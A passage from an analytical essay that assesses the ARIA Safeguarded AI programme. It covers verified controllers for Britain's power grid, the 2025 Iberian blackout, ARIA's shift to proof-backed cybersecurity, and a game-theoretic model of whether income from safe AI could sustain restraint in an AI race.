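| 2023 | £3.8 billion | |
| 2024 | £2.4 billion | about £1.0 billion |
| 2025 | £2.7 billion | £1.7 billion |
| 2026 | £3.1 billion | £2.0 billion |

Scottish wind farms often generate more than the lines to England can carry. NESO then pays some of the farms to stop and pays power stations further south to start. On 12 March 2026, a windy day with several Scottish lines out of service, balancing cost about £24.8 million. A week later, with little wind and no wind farm switched off, it cost £2.5 million.

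NESO's own benchmark for a month's costs, in millions of pounds, has only two variables:

28.76 + 0.87 × (wholesale price in £ per megawatt-hour) + 23.51 × (wind output in terawatt-hours)

For March 2026 this gives £281 million, but the actual cost was £373 million. NESO blames much of the difference on high wind in Scotland, where the network is most congested. Congestion was a problem again in November, when NESO warned four days in a row that it might run short of power. Watts (2026), in *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days*, points out that the generation left out of each warning because it was stuck behind full lines was larger than the shortfall. A controller can make better use of existing lines but can't build new ones. NESO forecasts that full lines will cost £3.9 billion in 2027, according to Anthony at GridteamAI.

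Dalrymple's argument applies most directly to reserve and response. According to NESO's *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2024 / 2025* (2025), the operator spent £362 million on reserve contracts and £92 million on response contracts, together about 17% of that year's total. The true share is somewhat higher because the report leaves out power that NESO bought in its half-hourly market.

Suppose a verified controller cut this spending by a fifth and the cost of full lines by a tenth. Both fractions are guesses. The savings would be about £90 million and £200 million a year, which together make up 9% of the total bill. ARIA wanted an application to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds, and the combined savings would meet that target, but the supplier would earn only part of them.

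Conventional engineering already achieves some of these savings without learned controllers. NESO pays for systems that automatically disconnect generators after a fault, as in the example of the two lines. It estimates that these systems, together with voltage and stability contracts, saved £118.6 million between April 2025 and February 2026.

### Learned solvers

Operators choose the output of power stations by solving an optimal power flow problem, which asks for the cheapest settings that meet demand and respect every limit on lines, voltages and generators. If we ignore losses, the power flowing along a line is

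P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and δ is the difference in phase between the ends. The full version of the problem, called AC, is slow to solve because of the products and the sine. Operators therefore often use a simpler version, called DC, which fixes every voltage at its nominal value and replaces sin δ with δ. For δ = 0.2 the second change overstates the flow by only 0.7%.

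A neural network can learn to estimate optimal power flow solutions from many solved examples. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports tests of two designs on 5,000 cases. Networks that predicted voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, but left small mismatches between generation and demand. Networks that predicted power output and then ran a standard calculation were 40 to 140 times faster and met all demand. Every network achieved at least 95.8% cost optimality.

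That leaves a gap of up to 4.2%. On a grid that spends £10 billion a year on generation, 4.2% is £420 million, nearly as much as NESO's contracts for reserve and response. An operator wouldn't risk that much to replace its main solver. The speed would be more useful for checking possible failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs. At one second each, checking the pairs would take nearly six days. A solver 140 times faster would take about an hour.

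Small average errors also don't rule out a dangerous one. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow: Worst-Case Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Venzke, Qu, Low and Chatzivasileiadis (2020) computed the worst violation a trained network could produce for any demand within a set range. They used the DC version of optimal power flow on test grids of up to 300 nodes, and the proven worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst found by sampling. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also verified networks that classify a grid's state as secure or insecure under the N−1 rule, on systems of up to 162 nodes, far fewer than a national grid has.

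Adding a repair step avoids the need to verify the network. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) follows the network with a short calculation that adjusts its output until supply equals demand and there is enough reserve. The method works on grids with tens of thousands of nodes. It only penalises breaches of line limits, so the guarantee doesn't cover overloads. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) applies hard constraints when converting the DC answer to an AC one.

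The guarantees are strongest for the DC version, which assumes that every voltage is normal, so a proof about it can't rule out a blackout caused by high voltage.

### Learned controllers

France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software has to keep a simulated grid going while lines fail and demand changes. A reinforcement learning agent developed by Yoon and colleagues won a 2020 round on a grid with 36 substations. Their paper, *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021), describes how the agent rearranges connections inside substations and acts only when a line is close to overload. The agent has no safety proof, but a design like this would suit runtime assurance, because the operator could simulate each proposed change before making it.

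The closest example to live use is in China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province's electricity company. The prototype exchanged data with the control system every five minutes and proposed actions to regulate voltages and reduce losses. The evidence for it came from tests on snapshots of the real grid, and the paper doesn't offer a formal proof.

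No national operator appears to have let a learned controller with a safety certificate run any part of its grid. NESO has automated some of its work, though, through the Open Balancing Platform, which it launched in December 2023 to let engineers send instructions to many small units at once. By March 2026, NESO was dispatching more than fifteen times as much battery power as in April 2023. The platform relies on conventional optimisation, so it shows that operators will buy automation but not that they will buy verified AI.

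### Would it have prevented the Iberian blackout?

Dalrymple's leading example is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. He cites at least eight deaths and estimated damage in the billions of euros. Spanish investigators were still working when he wrote, and he repeated an early theory about fluctuating renewable output and problems with synchronisation. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its conclusions in March 2026.

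The cause was mainly poor control of voltage. Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines produce it. Spanish rules had wind and solar farms absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains, so the voltage rose whenever their output fell. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence:

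- From 12:32:00 voltages rose at many points, while large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW.
- At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, taking 355 MW with it.
- At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 MW more followed within two seconds.
- At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France failed five seconds later.

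A fast controller might have stopped the cascade in Spain. The grid had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but engineers switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there wasn't time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reactive margin could have prevented the cascade. The Jiangsu prototype, which received data every five minutes, would have been too slow.

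But the controller needn't have been learned or verified. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes its solutions as "already technologically deployable". The blackout gives operators a reason to improve present practice, which raises P, so a verified controller would add less.

A proof would also have depended on a model that was wrong in several places. Some generators disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay on. Several large conventional plants often failed to provide the reactive power expected of them. Rooftop solar systems, which operators could barely observe, also disconnected. A valid proof that assumed compliance with the grid code would therefore not have applied to the real grid. Monitoring might not have caught these errors either, since Digital Substation reports that Spain had too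 few fast sensors to fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations.

The specification would also have needed care. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but Europe's incident classification scheme counts high voltage only after 30 seconds. According to the panel's text, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the oscillations before the blackout didn't break any of the scheme's criteria. An engineer who borrowed the scheme's thresholds, which are meant for reporting incidents rather than controlling a grid, would have missed the cascade until it was too late. Spain's automatic defence plans had a similar flaw. They disconnected customers as designed, but their designers had prepared for falling frequency, not rising voltage.

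Verification might have been more useful months earlier, to audit the rules. Spain let its 400-kilovolt lines reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A verifier given those two rules would probably have failed to find a certificate, which would have shown how little margin the rules left. Power Magazine calls the morning of the blackout unremarkable, with voltages on the 400-kilovolt network mostly within bounds, though increasingly variable. This fits Dalrymple's claim that operators don't know how close they are to a blackout, although in Spain knowing would have led to wider margins and higher costs.

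### Who pays and who saves

Suppose a controller saves £100 million a year and a national blackout costs £5 billion. Ignoring the price of the controller, consumers gain only if it raises the yearly chance of a blackout by less than 2 percentage points. Trial operation would take too long to show this. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need 150 years without a blackout to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 2%. A buyer worried about blackouts has good reason to want a proof, provided the model behind it is right.

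Consumers, rather than the grid operator, would receive the savings from a verified controller and bear most of the losses. Britain's operator, NESO, recovers its balancing costs through charges that it says were about 4% of an average household's electricity bill in 2023–24. Cutting those costs by 9% would have reduced the bill by less than 0.4%. Until March 2018, the regulator, Ofgem, ran a scheme that let the operator keep a share of any savings against a target. Ofgem now assesses value for money but no longer scores balancing costs against a fixed benchmark, and under the rules for 2026 to 2028 NESO publishes them for transparency.

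Grid operators also pay little for blackouts. In August 2019, about a million British customers lost power after a lightning strike and the failure of two generators. The generators' owners each paid £4.5 million into a consumer fund and a local network company paid £1.5 million, but the system operator paid nothing. Its managers still risk public blame after a blackout, and a cheaper grid would do little to protect them from it.

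A grid operator that gets blamed for blackouts but keeps no savings will tend to leave its safety margins alone. A certificate might reassure its engineers, but they couldn't cut the margins on that basis, because the operator's licence requires it to follow a security standard that includes the N−1 rule. Ofgem would have to accept the proof as well. Cost pressure may make cuts more likely. Watts reports that November included the grid's most expensive day since at least 2017, and that NESO's £1 billion loan might not last until April.

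Unverified AI can also provide some of the savings without controlling anything. In March 2026, NESO's day-ahead demand forecast was wrong by 985 MW on average, mostly because of errors in forecasting solar output. Better forecasts reduce the reserve NESO has to buy, and an engineer still makes the decision. A verified controller has to do better than an engineer using unverified AI, so operators are more likely to buy one first for a narrow task that is too fast for people, such as switching reactors.

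### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act would cover a verified controller sold to the Spanish operator, though it doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The supplier has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. People must be able to oversee the system and override it. The Act doesn't require a proof, and suppliers in this category assess their own compliance without an outside inspector.

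These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need weren't ready.

It isn't clear which controllers the Act covers. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A learned alarm would clearly count, but a learned system that dispatches power stations might not. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. So with runtime assurance, a hand-written monitor and its proof could fall outside the Act while the neural network that the monitor supervises falls inside it.

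Where the Act does apply, it imposes the same duties on learned controllers whether or not they have certificates. It therefore raises the cost of both kinds and does little to close the gap between them, unless the standards let a certificate replace some of the other evidence of robustness.

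## What happened when the British agency ARIA tried it?

ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator in a field like electricity or transport would be using a verified controller in its everyday work. It funded a round of pilot projects, then cancelled the phase in which teams would have built products. Its new funding for applications goes to cybersecurity. No operator seems to have decided whether to buy a verified controller, so the programme left the entry claim untested.

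### The plan

The £59 million programme began in 2024 with three strands. One would produce the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A machine learning strand would train AI models to use those tools, and an applications strand would apply the results in particular industries. Applications were originally going to come last, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the agency moved its call for pilots to second, right after the call for theory, because of feedback on the first thesis. The change was meant to let users' needs shape the tools.

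Dalrymple opened the call in August 2024. The aim was to rebut the view that guaranteed safe AI would be worth nothing extra to an economy that already had mainstream AI. That view is close to the third doubt in the thesis. Applications suitable for an early demonstration would probably meet seven criteria:

- The problem comes in easier and harder versions, so a team can start small.
- Scientists already understand it and can measure what matters. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts.
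- It isn't so chaotic that small errors in the starting measurements ruin every prediction.
- Users need to trust the system, and unreliability is keeping automation out.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
- Operators already have some method, however rough or costly, to compare the new one with.

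Most of these criteria select problems where a proof is feasible, and only those about trust and value concern the market. As in the thesis, the comparison is with present practice, not with mainstream AI.

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot teams, which could work until the end of March 2026. It invited product developers, and operators willing to describe their needs and share information about their current performance. In a second phase, two to four teams would split a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (the call contains both figures) to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The two phases together came to less than a quarter of the programme's budget.

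Each team of developers in the pilots had to deliver a set of test problems, a list of requirements, data or simulators, ways of evaluating a controller, and a credible path to deployment, but not a finished controller. The teams would write their models by hand or find existing ones, because the AI tools for writing them didn't exist yet. ARIA planned to use the test problems as benchmarks for the rest of the programme.

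Dalrymple left out verified software, an obvious market. It was highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper because the logic of the specification already contains the world model. But ARIA's mission is to change people's ideas of what is possible or valuable, and Dalrymple thought AI researchers already saw verified software as both. The call therefore covered only cyber-physical systems, such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA planned a separate call that would be open to verified software.

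### The pilots

Nine teams were taking part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). If ARIA spent the whole budget on these nine teams, each received about £600,000 on average.

SAGEflex, one of the Oxford projects, focuses on the power grid. Great Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, and small changes in when they run could free up as much energy as several large power plants. Controlling them all from one place would be too complex, so SAGEflex uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together. Its leader, the power systems engineer Thomas Morstyn, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption".

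If Morstyn is right, operators want this kind of AI and are holding back only for lack of a guarantee, which would support the entry claim. But this was the reason for starting the project, not one of its findings. The engineering is also hard. Verifiers already struggle with a dozen state variables, so a guarantee for millions of devices would have to combine proofs about small groups or rely on monitors. The team set out to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing controllers.

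Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead the other Oxford project, which analyses AI that runs business processes. They use probabilistic models and PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. Yoshida's group and Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, are also working on AI for designing trials. The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca have a project on biopharmaceutical manufacturing that runs from January 2025 to November 2027, twenty months after ARIA had expected the pilots to finish. Neither Lindus Health nor Birmingham appears to have published results.

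The fullest public account comes from HASH, a startup that studied the supply chains of drug companies. During 2025 its staff held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, and described the findings in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which ARIA published. HASH also worked with Oxford and other teams to turn a library of supply chain processes into mathematical models, and created synthetic data to test them on.

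One of HASH's proposals shows how a gatekeeper might work in this industry. Many drugs have to stay between 2 and 8°C, and a shipment that gets too warm may have to be thrown away. HASH cites an estimate by the health data company IQVIA that such failures cost the industry more than $35 billion a year. An AI system would forecast which shipments are at risk and reroute or pause them. The world model would include the weather, the alternative routes, how quickly each drug degrades and whether a replacement is available. The specification would forbid delivering a product that had failed a temperature check.

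HASH's specification also requires the system always to detect a temperature breach correctly. A proof about the controller cannot guarantee this alone, because detection depends on the thermometers working and being in the right part of the lorry. A controller would save only some of the $35 billion the industry loses.

The interviews offer a little evidence about demand. Some companies were working towards supply chains that would detect a disruption and respond with hardly any human involvement, while others were only trying out AI for tasks such as drafting meeting minutes. In the near term, many interviewees wanted to check, approve and change an AI system's decisions before they took effect, rather than have full automation. Large companies were also reluctant to send data to outside suppliers, which can set off long security reviews.

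Interviewees also said that users who can't see how an AI tool reached a recommendation often repeat the analysis by hand, even when the tool makes few errors, so it adds work instead of saving it. A certificate could replace some of this checking, but only for people who trust the world model behind it. Planners in these companies routinely correct their existing models for known flaws, such as forecasts distorted by the COVID pandemic or tariffs that nobody has entered yet, so they might check the world model instead of the recommendation.

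HASH concluded that the path to verified AI would probably start with products in a supporting role. In supplier management, for example, the first step would be to combine scattered records into a single view of each supplier's performance. HASH expects this to be useful even before anyone adds verified recommendations. But such a product needs no proof, so any AI company could sell it, and a seller of verified AI would have no advantage in the first sale.

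These findings are only a rough guide to what companies would buy, because HASH sells software for this market and interviewees don't have to pay for what they say they want. In November 2026 ARIA reported that HASH was still working with industrial partners to build and test products.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cut the machine learning strand first. In 2025 it had offered £18 million to one organisation to host all the research on training AI models to build world models, reason about them and verify controllers. The organisation had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, with a final deadline of 1 October.

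Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had exceeded expectations too. General-purpose models would therefore soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to develop anyway.

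This forecast has held up well for software proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified their operating system kernel with Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product. World models of physical systems are a harder test, and the pilots have published little evidence of how well general-purpose models can write them.

A few months later, in early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second applications phase. It let the pilots finish and considered extending a small number that had made exceptional progress. ARIA explained that the applications strand was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of supplying AI than a general-purpose chat service. But AI had advanced faster than ARIA projected, and the agency now rejected its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI", which people can use for harm as well as good, might stay off the open market.

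ARIA didn't spell out the argument, but it probably goes like this. If developers or governments had kept the most dangerous models off the open market, an electricity company that wanted to use one would have needed a restricted way to do so, such as a gatekeeper. A successful demonstration would have shown that restricting access costs little, which would have been a reason to keep the restrictions. Once anyone can use the model directly, the demonstration comes too late to influence its release, and the gatekeeper has to compete with an unrestricted product that is already on sale (U in the buyer's choice).

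This argument doesn't apply to a buyer whose regulator bars unverified AI. European aviation guidance excludes learned components from the most critical functions whether or not the public can use a powerful chatbot. ARIA mainly gave up the hope of changing how companies release general-purpose AI. A few months later, Ammann judged that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, which fits this reading.

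Dalrymple gave another reason, which does concern the customers. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology than in physical industries. A software team can find out within weeks whether a component withstands attack, whereas a grid operator would need to test a controller, persuade its regulator and wait through a few winters. General-purpose AI keeps improving in the meantime, which weakens the case for starting in regulated markets even if the products would eventually sell.

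### Cybersecurity first

By May 2026 Ammann had reorganised the programme into two strands, tooling and applications. The £18 million from the machine learning strand went to the tooling strand, which is building an open-source toolkit for fleets of AI agents. The agents would store models, specifications and proofs in a shared database that can reject any entry without a valid proof. Dalrymple's programme had focused on controllers for physical systems, but the toolkit is also meant for software, computer chips and scientific models.

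The applications strand now starts with cybersecurity, for reasons Ammann gave in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published by SoTA Letters. Anthropic's models had reportedly found thousands of security flaws, including one in Linux that had gone unnoticed since 2003 and one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for careful auditing. Attackers and defenders can both use such models, but defenders also have to install every fix on old systems that can't easily be switched off. ARIA added in its call for proposals that a defender has to secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one.

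Defenders who fix flaws one at a time therefore fall behind, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. HACMS had shown that this works on a helicopter, and Ammann thinks cost is the main reason it never became standard practice. She cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

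ARIA initially offered £20 million for a programme in which teams build software components with machine-checked security proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team attacks the results in every cycle. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each building team could receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. By November 2026 ARIA had chosen eight projects and given them £22 million, about four times the budget of all the earlier pilots. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open and reviews new applications every quarter.

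This is the verified software that Dalrymple had left out in 2024 because people already thought it possible. The change is defensible, since nobody in 2024 had verified production software on the scale that ARIA now wants. But the experiment is now a different one, because a verified operating system competes with ordinary operating systems rather than with unverified AI, and the people who install it don't have to let a learned controller run anything.

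The new projects could still provide some evidence for the entry claim. Dalrymple's favourite example in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to have dedicated wires and now often communicate over the internet. If a grid operator bought one because of its proof, that would show that such buyers value proofs, and it would be better evidence than an interview. However, a firewall has a much shorter specification than a grid controller and doesn't need a model of the weather.

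Ammann still wants to develop controllers, moving on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so teams chosen in such a call would have less than a year, whereas the original pilots had up to 15 months just to define their problems. Her thesis defines success within the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points", replacing the goal of an operator using a system by 2028. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends.

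### How much did the test reveal?

The cancellation is weak evidence against the entry claim. ARIA had planned to decide on the second phase in early 2026, based on the pilots, which is roughly when it cancelled. If several operators had been eager to buy, ARIA would have had a good reason to keep at least a small second phase. But it didn't mention disappointing pilots among its reasons, and it had redirected the programme months before the pilots were due to finish.

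Even a completed programme would have been an easier test than the open market, because ARIA would have paid for much of the development and the operator would have faced a lower C than an ordinary customer. In the invented example of the buyer's choice, verified AI is worth 70, present practice is worth 40 and unverified AI is barred. If proof cost 40 a year, verified AI would be worth only 30 to a buyer who paid for all of it, and would lose to present practice. If a public agency paid 30 of the 40, it would be worth 60 and would win. An operator using the product in 2028 would have shown that the technology worked and that somebody was willing to rely on it, but not that it could compete without a subsidy.

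ARIA's reasons are stronger evidence against the offset claim. Dalrymple built a £59 million programme around the idea, but within two years ARIA had concluded that general-purpose AI was moving too fast for the original plan. This was a judgment about timing, and ARIA published no estimate of what verified controllers might earn. Faster AI progress also makes proofs easier to produce, which is why ARIA expanded the tooling. But that doesn't slow the release of unverified models, and the original plan had counted on the possibility that the most dangerous ones would stay off the open market.

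## Could income from these markets make up for the cost of safety?

Dalrymple thought rival developers or countries could each gain by using superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees if those systems provided at least 5% of unconstrained AI's value and the restraint lasted less than 15 years. The restraint would end once the world was safe enough for unconstrained AI. An appendix to the 2024 thesis supports both conditions with a small game that puts numbers on the offset claim.

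### The game

Two players in a race each choose between safe design and mainstream AI, the thesis's name for unverified general AI. The winner's technology either turns out to be aligned or causes an accident, meaning a catastrophe for both players. An accident has a payoff of 0, and winning with aligned mainstream AI has a payoff of 1.

The game has eight inputs:

- T is the length of the restraint in years.
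- α₀ is the share of mainstream AI's value that safe systems earn during those years.
- γ is the yearly discount factor, or what £1 next year is worth today. Dalrymple used 1/1.0533, from the US central bank's interest rate of 5.33%.
- α is the share of mainstream AI's total value that safe design keeps. It follows from T, α₀ and γ.
- β is what a player gets from losing to aligned mainstream AI, set at 0.1.
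- s is the probability of an accident with safe design, set at 0.6%.
- m is the probability of an accident with mainstream AI, set at 50%.
- w is the chance that a player with a safe design beats a player with mainstream AI, set at 5%.

If both players choose the same strategy, each wins half the time. Dalrymple also assumes that a safe winner would share the gains, so a player who loses to a safe design gets at least 99% of what the winner gets.

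To find α, suppose mainstream AI would produce value at a steady rate forever. With k = −ln γ, all of that value is worth 1/k today. The part that arrives in the first T years is worth (1 − γᵀ)/k, and the part that arrives later is worth γᵀ/k. Players who hold back earn α₀ of the first part and all of the second, because they switch to unconstrained AI once the restraint ends. Dividing by 1/k gives

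α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Dalrymple's main example is a restraint of 10 years with α₀ at 16.9%. Since γ¹⁰ is 0.595, the first ten years hold 40.5% of the total value, and

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.068 + 0.595 = 0.663

The four payoffs follow from this:

- If both players choose safe design, each gets 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 = 0.66. The 0.995 is the average of a winner's full share and a loser's 99%.
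- A player who chooses safe design against mainstream AI wins 5% of the time, which is worth 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 = 0.033. The other 95% is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.048, for a total of 0.08.
- A player who builds mainstream AI against a safe design gets 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 from winning and 0.033 from losing to a rival who shares, for a total of 0.51.
- If both build mainstream AI, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28.

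| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player builds mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You build mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. You do better by holding back if the other player holds back (0.66 against 0.51), and by racing if they race (0.28 against 0.08). Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Both players prefer joint restraint, but on these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if you think the other player is at least 57% likely to do the same.

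### What the income adds

Only 7 of the 66 points of α come from income during the restraint. The other 59 come from the unconstrained AI that both players get afterwards.

Joint restraint is stable if neither player gains by defecting, which requires

0.994 × 0.995 × α ≥ 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × α

or α ≥ 0.505. When α is between 0.278 and 0.505, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both players would be better off holding back together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Below 0.278 it is a deadlock, in which both prefer the race even to joint restraint.

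With no income at all, α equals γᵀ, which stays above 0.505 for 13.1 years. Income becomes necessary only when the restraint lasts longer.

| Length of restraint | α with no income | Smallest α₀ that makes restraint stable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.59 | 0 |
| 13 years | 0.51 | 0 |
| 15 years | 0.46 | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.35 | 23% |
| 30 years | 0.21 | 37% |

The thesis's two conditions are slightly inconsistent at their limits. A restraint of 15 years with income of 5% gives an α of 0.486, which is a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid this at that income, the restraint has to be shorter than about 14.2 years.

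Dalrymple plotted how he thought people saw the choice in 2024, with 30 years of research needed and income (α₀) of 3%. Those values give an α of 0.23, which makes the game a deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%, which gives an α of 0.54, a stag hunt. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait. At 13 years, the game would be a stag hunt even with no income. At 30 years, raising income to 20% would only turn the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

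The income makes restraint less risky. In the ten-year example, a player without income during the restraint would have to be 70% sure that the other player would hold back, instead of 57%. A good way of checking on the other player could also provide that extra confidence.

### When the rival does not hold back

In this game, income from hospitals and power grids isn't enough to let a company stay out of the race by itself, though some supporters of the bet might hope it would be. Against a rival who builds mainstream AI, safe design has a payoff of 0.08 and racing has a payoff of 0.28. Even if α were 1, which would remove the cost of safety, the payoff from safe design would rise only to 0.10.

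At the example's α of 0.66, safe design would become the better reply only if its chance of winning rose from 5% to about 37%, or if the accident risk of mainstream AI rose from 50% to about 93%. A 5% chance of winning means the race is very decisive, so giving up speed almost always means losing. Using a different race model, *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most assumptions.

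The game is biased against the offset claim in one respect, because a player who holds back and loses gets no credit for what it earned along the way. A supplier of verified controllers would keep its customers' money while a rival raced ahead. If we add ten years of that income to the losing player's payoff, and generously assume that an accident never wipes it out, the payoff from safe design is about 0.15 with α₀ at 16.9%, still well below the 0.28 from racing. To match racing, the supplier would have to earn about 49% of mainstream AI's value for ten years.

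In the game, then, income from these markets can offset the cost of safety for developers acting together, but not for one acting alone. When developers act together, the length of their restraint matters much more than the income. Reaching an agreement is the difficult part, and ARIA has since come to think a timely consensus is less likely.

### How likely is an accident?

The accident risk of mainstream AI, m, matters more than any other input. Joint restraint is stable only if α, the share of value that safe design keeps, is at least about 1.01 × (1 − m), which is roughly the chance that mainstream AI goes well.

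| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Smallest stable α | Longest stable restraint with no income | α₀ needed for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.8 years | 90% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.8 years | 78% |
| 15% | 0.86 | 2.9 years | 65% |
| 25% | 0.76 | 5.3 years | 40% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 13.1 years | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 26.5 years | 0 |

Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident answer to a question with two possible outcomes, using a mathematical argument about the distance between probability distributions. He didn't estimate it from evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for the risk of catastrophe when a country races, based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median forecast of human extinction is often about 5%, but they give higher probabilities to a wider range of disasters. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and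 51% saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster.

At 15%, the ten-year restraint would need safe systems to earn 65% of what mainstream AI would, far beyond the thesis's 16.9%.

For a ten-year restraint, income of 16.9% turns an unstable agreement into a stable one only if the players put the accident risk between 34% and 41%. Below 34% the income is too small, and above 41% the agreement is stable without it. With income of 5%, the range is only 39% to 41%.

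Dalrymple himself no longer expects a joint slowdown. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but people's estimates have fallen since about 2024. He now thinks restraint is "a dominated strategy" for many of the players, meaning they do better by racing, whatever the others do. He puts his own probability of doom below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022. That figure covers several kinds of disaster, so it isn't the same as m. But if the players used 5% for m, joint restraint without income would be stable for only about nine months.

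He also blames China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines. That effort may fail, but he thinks it is credible enough to make Chinese leaders unwilling to agree to a slowdown.

### How bad is an accident?

In the game, a player who held back forever and earned nothing would have an α of 0, which is also the payoff for an accident. This assumes that a world without AI's benefits is no better than a catastrophe. Few people would agree, and the assumption makes restraint look worse than it should.

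*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game in which players can have reason to hold back without any income to offset the cost. A player gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, gains W by winning the race safely and loses D in a catastrophe. If the other side holds back, racing is worth (1 − m)W − mD, where m is the probability of catastrophe. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, when m is greater than W/(W + D). Each player then does better by holding back if the other does too, so neither needs an offset. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk only has to exceed 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the risk only has to exceed 1%.

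One commenter on the post argues that W could be as large as D for someone who values what a winner could do with the universe's resources, or who expects AI to cure ageing. The threshold would then be 50%.

We can put the same change into Dalrymple's game by giving an accident a payoff of −D while keeping 1 for a win. With an accident risk of 10% and a restraint of ten years, the safe systems would need to earn:

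- 78% of mainstream AI's value if D is 0, as in the thesis
- 54% if D is 1
- 31% if D is 2
- 7% if D is 3
- nothing if D is 4 or more

Income from regulated markets could cover the small shortfall if D is about 3. It would be unnecessary if D is a little larger and insufficient if D is a little smaller. Nobody can measure D that accurately, so the income is unlikely to determine whether the cost of safety is covered.

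If D is large enough, holding back is better even against a rival who races, because a safe player still has a small chance of winning and so of preventing the accident. D has to reach about 8 with the thesis's 50% accident risk, and about 80 with a 10% risk.

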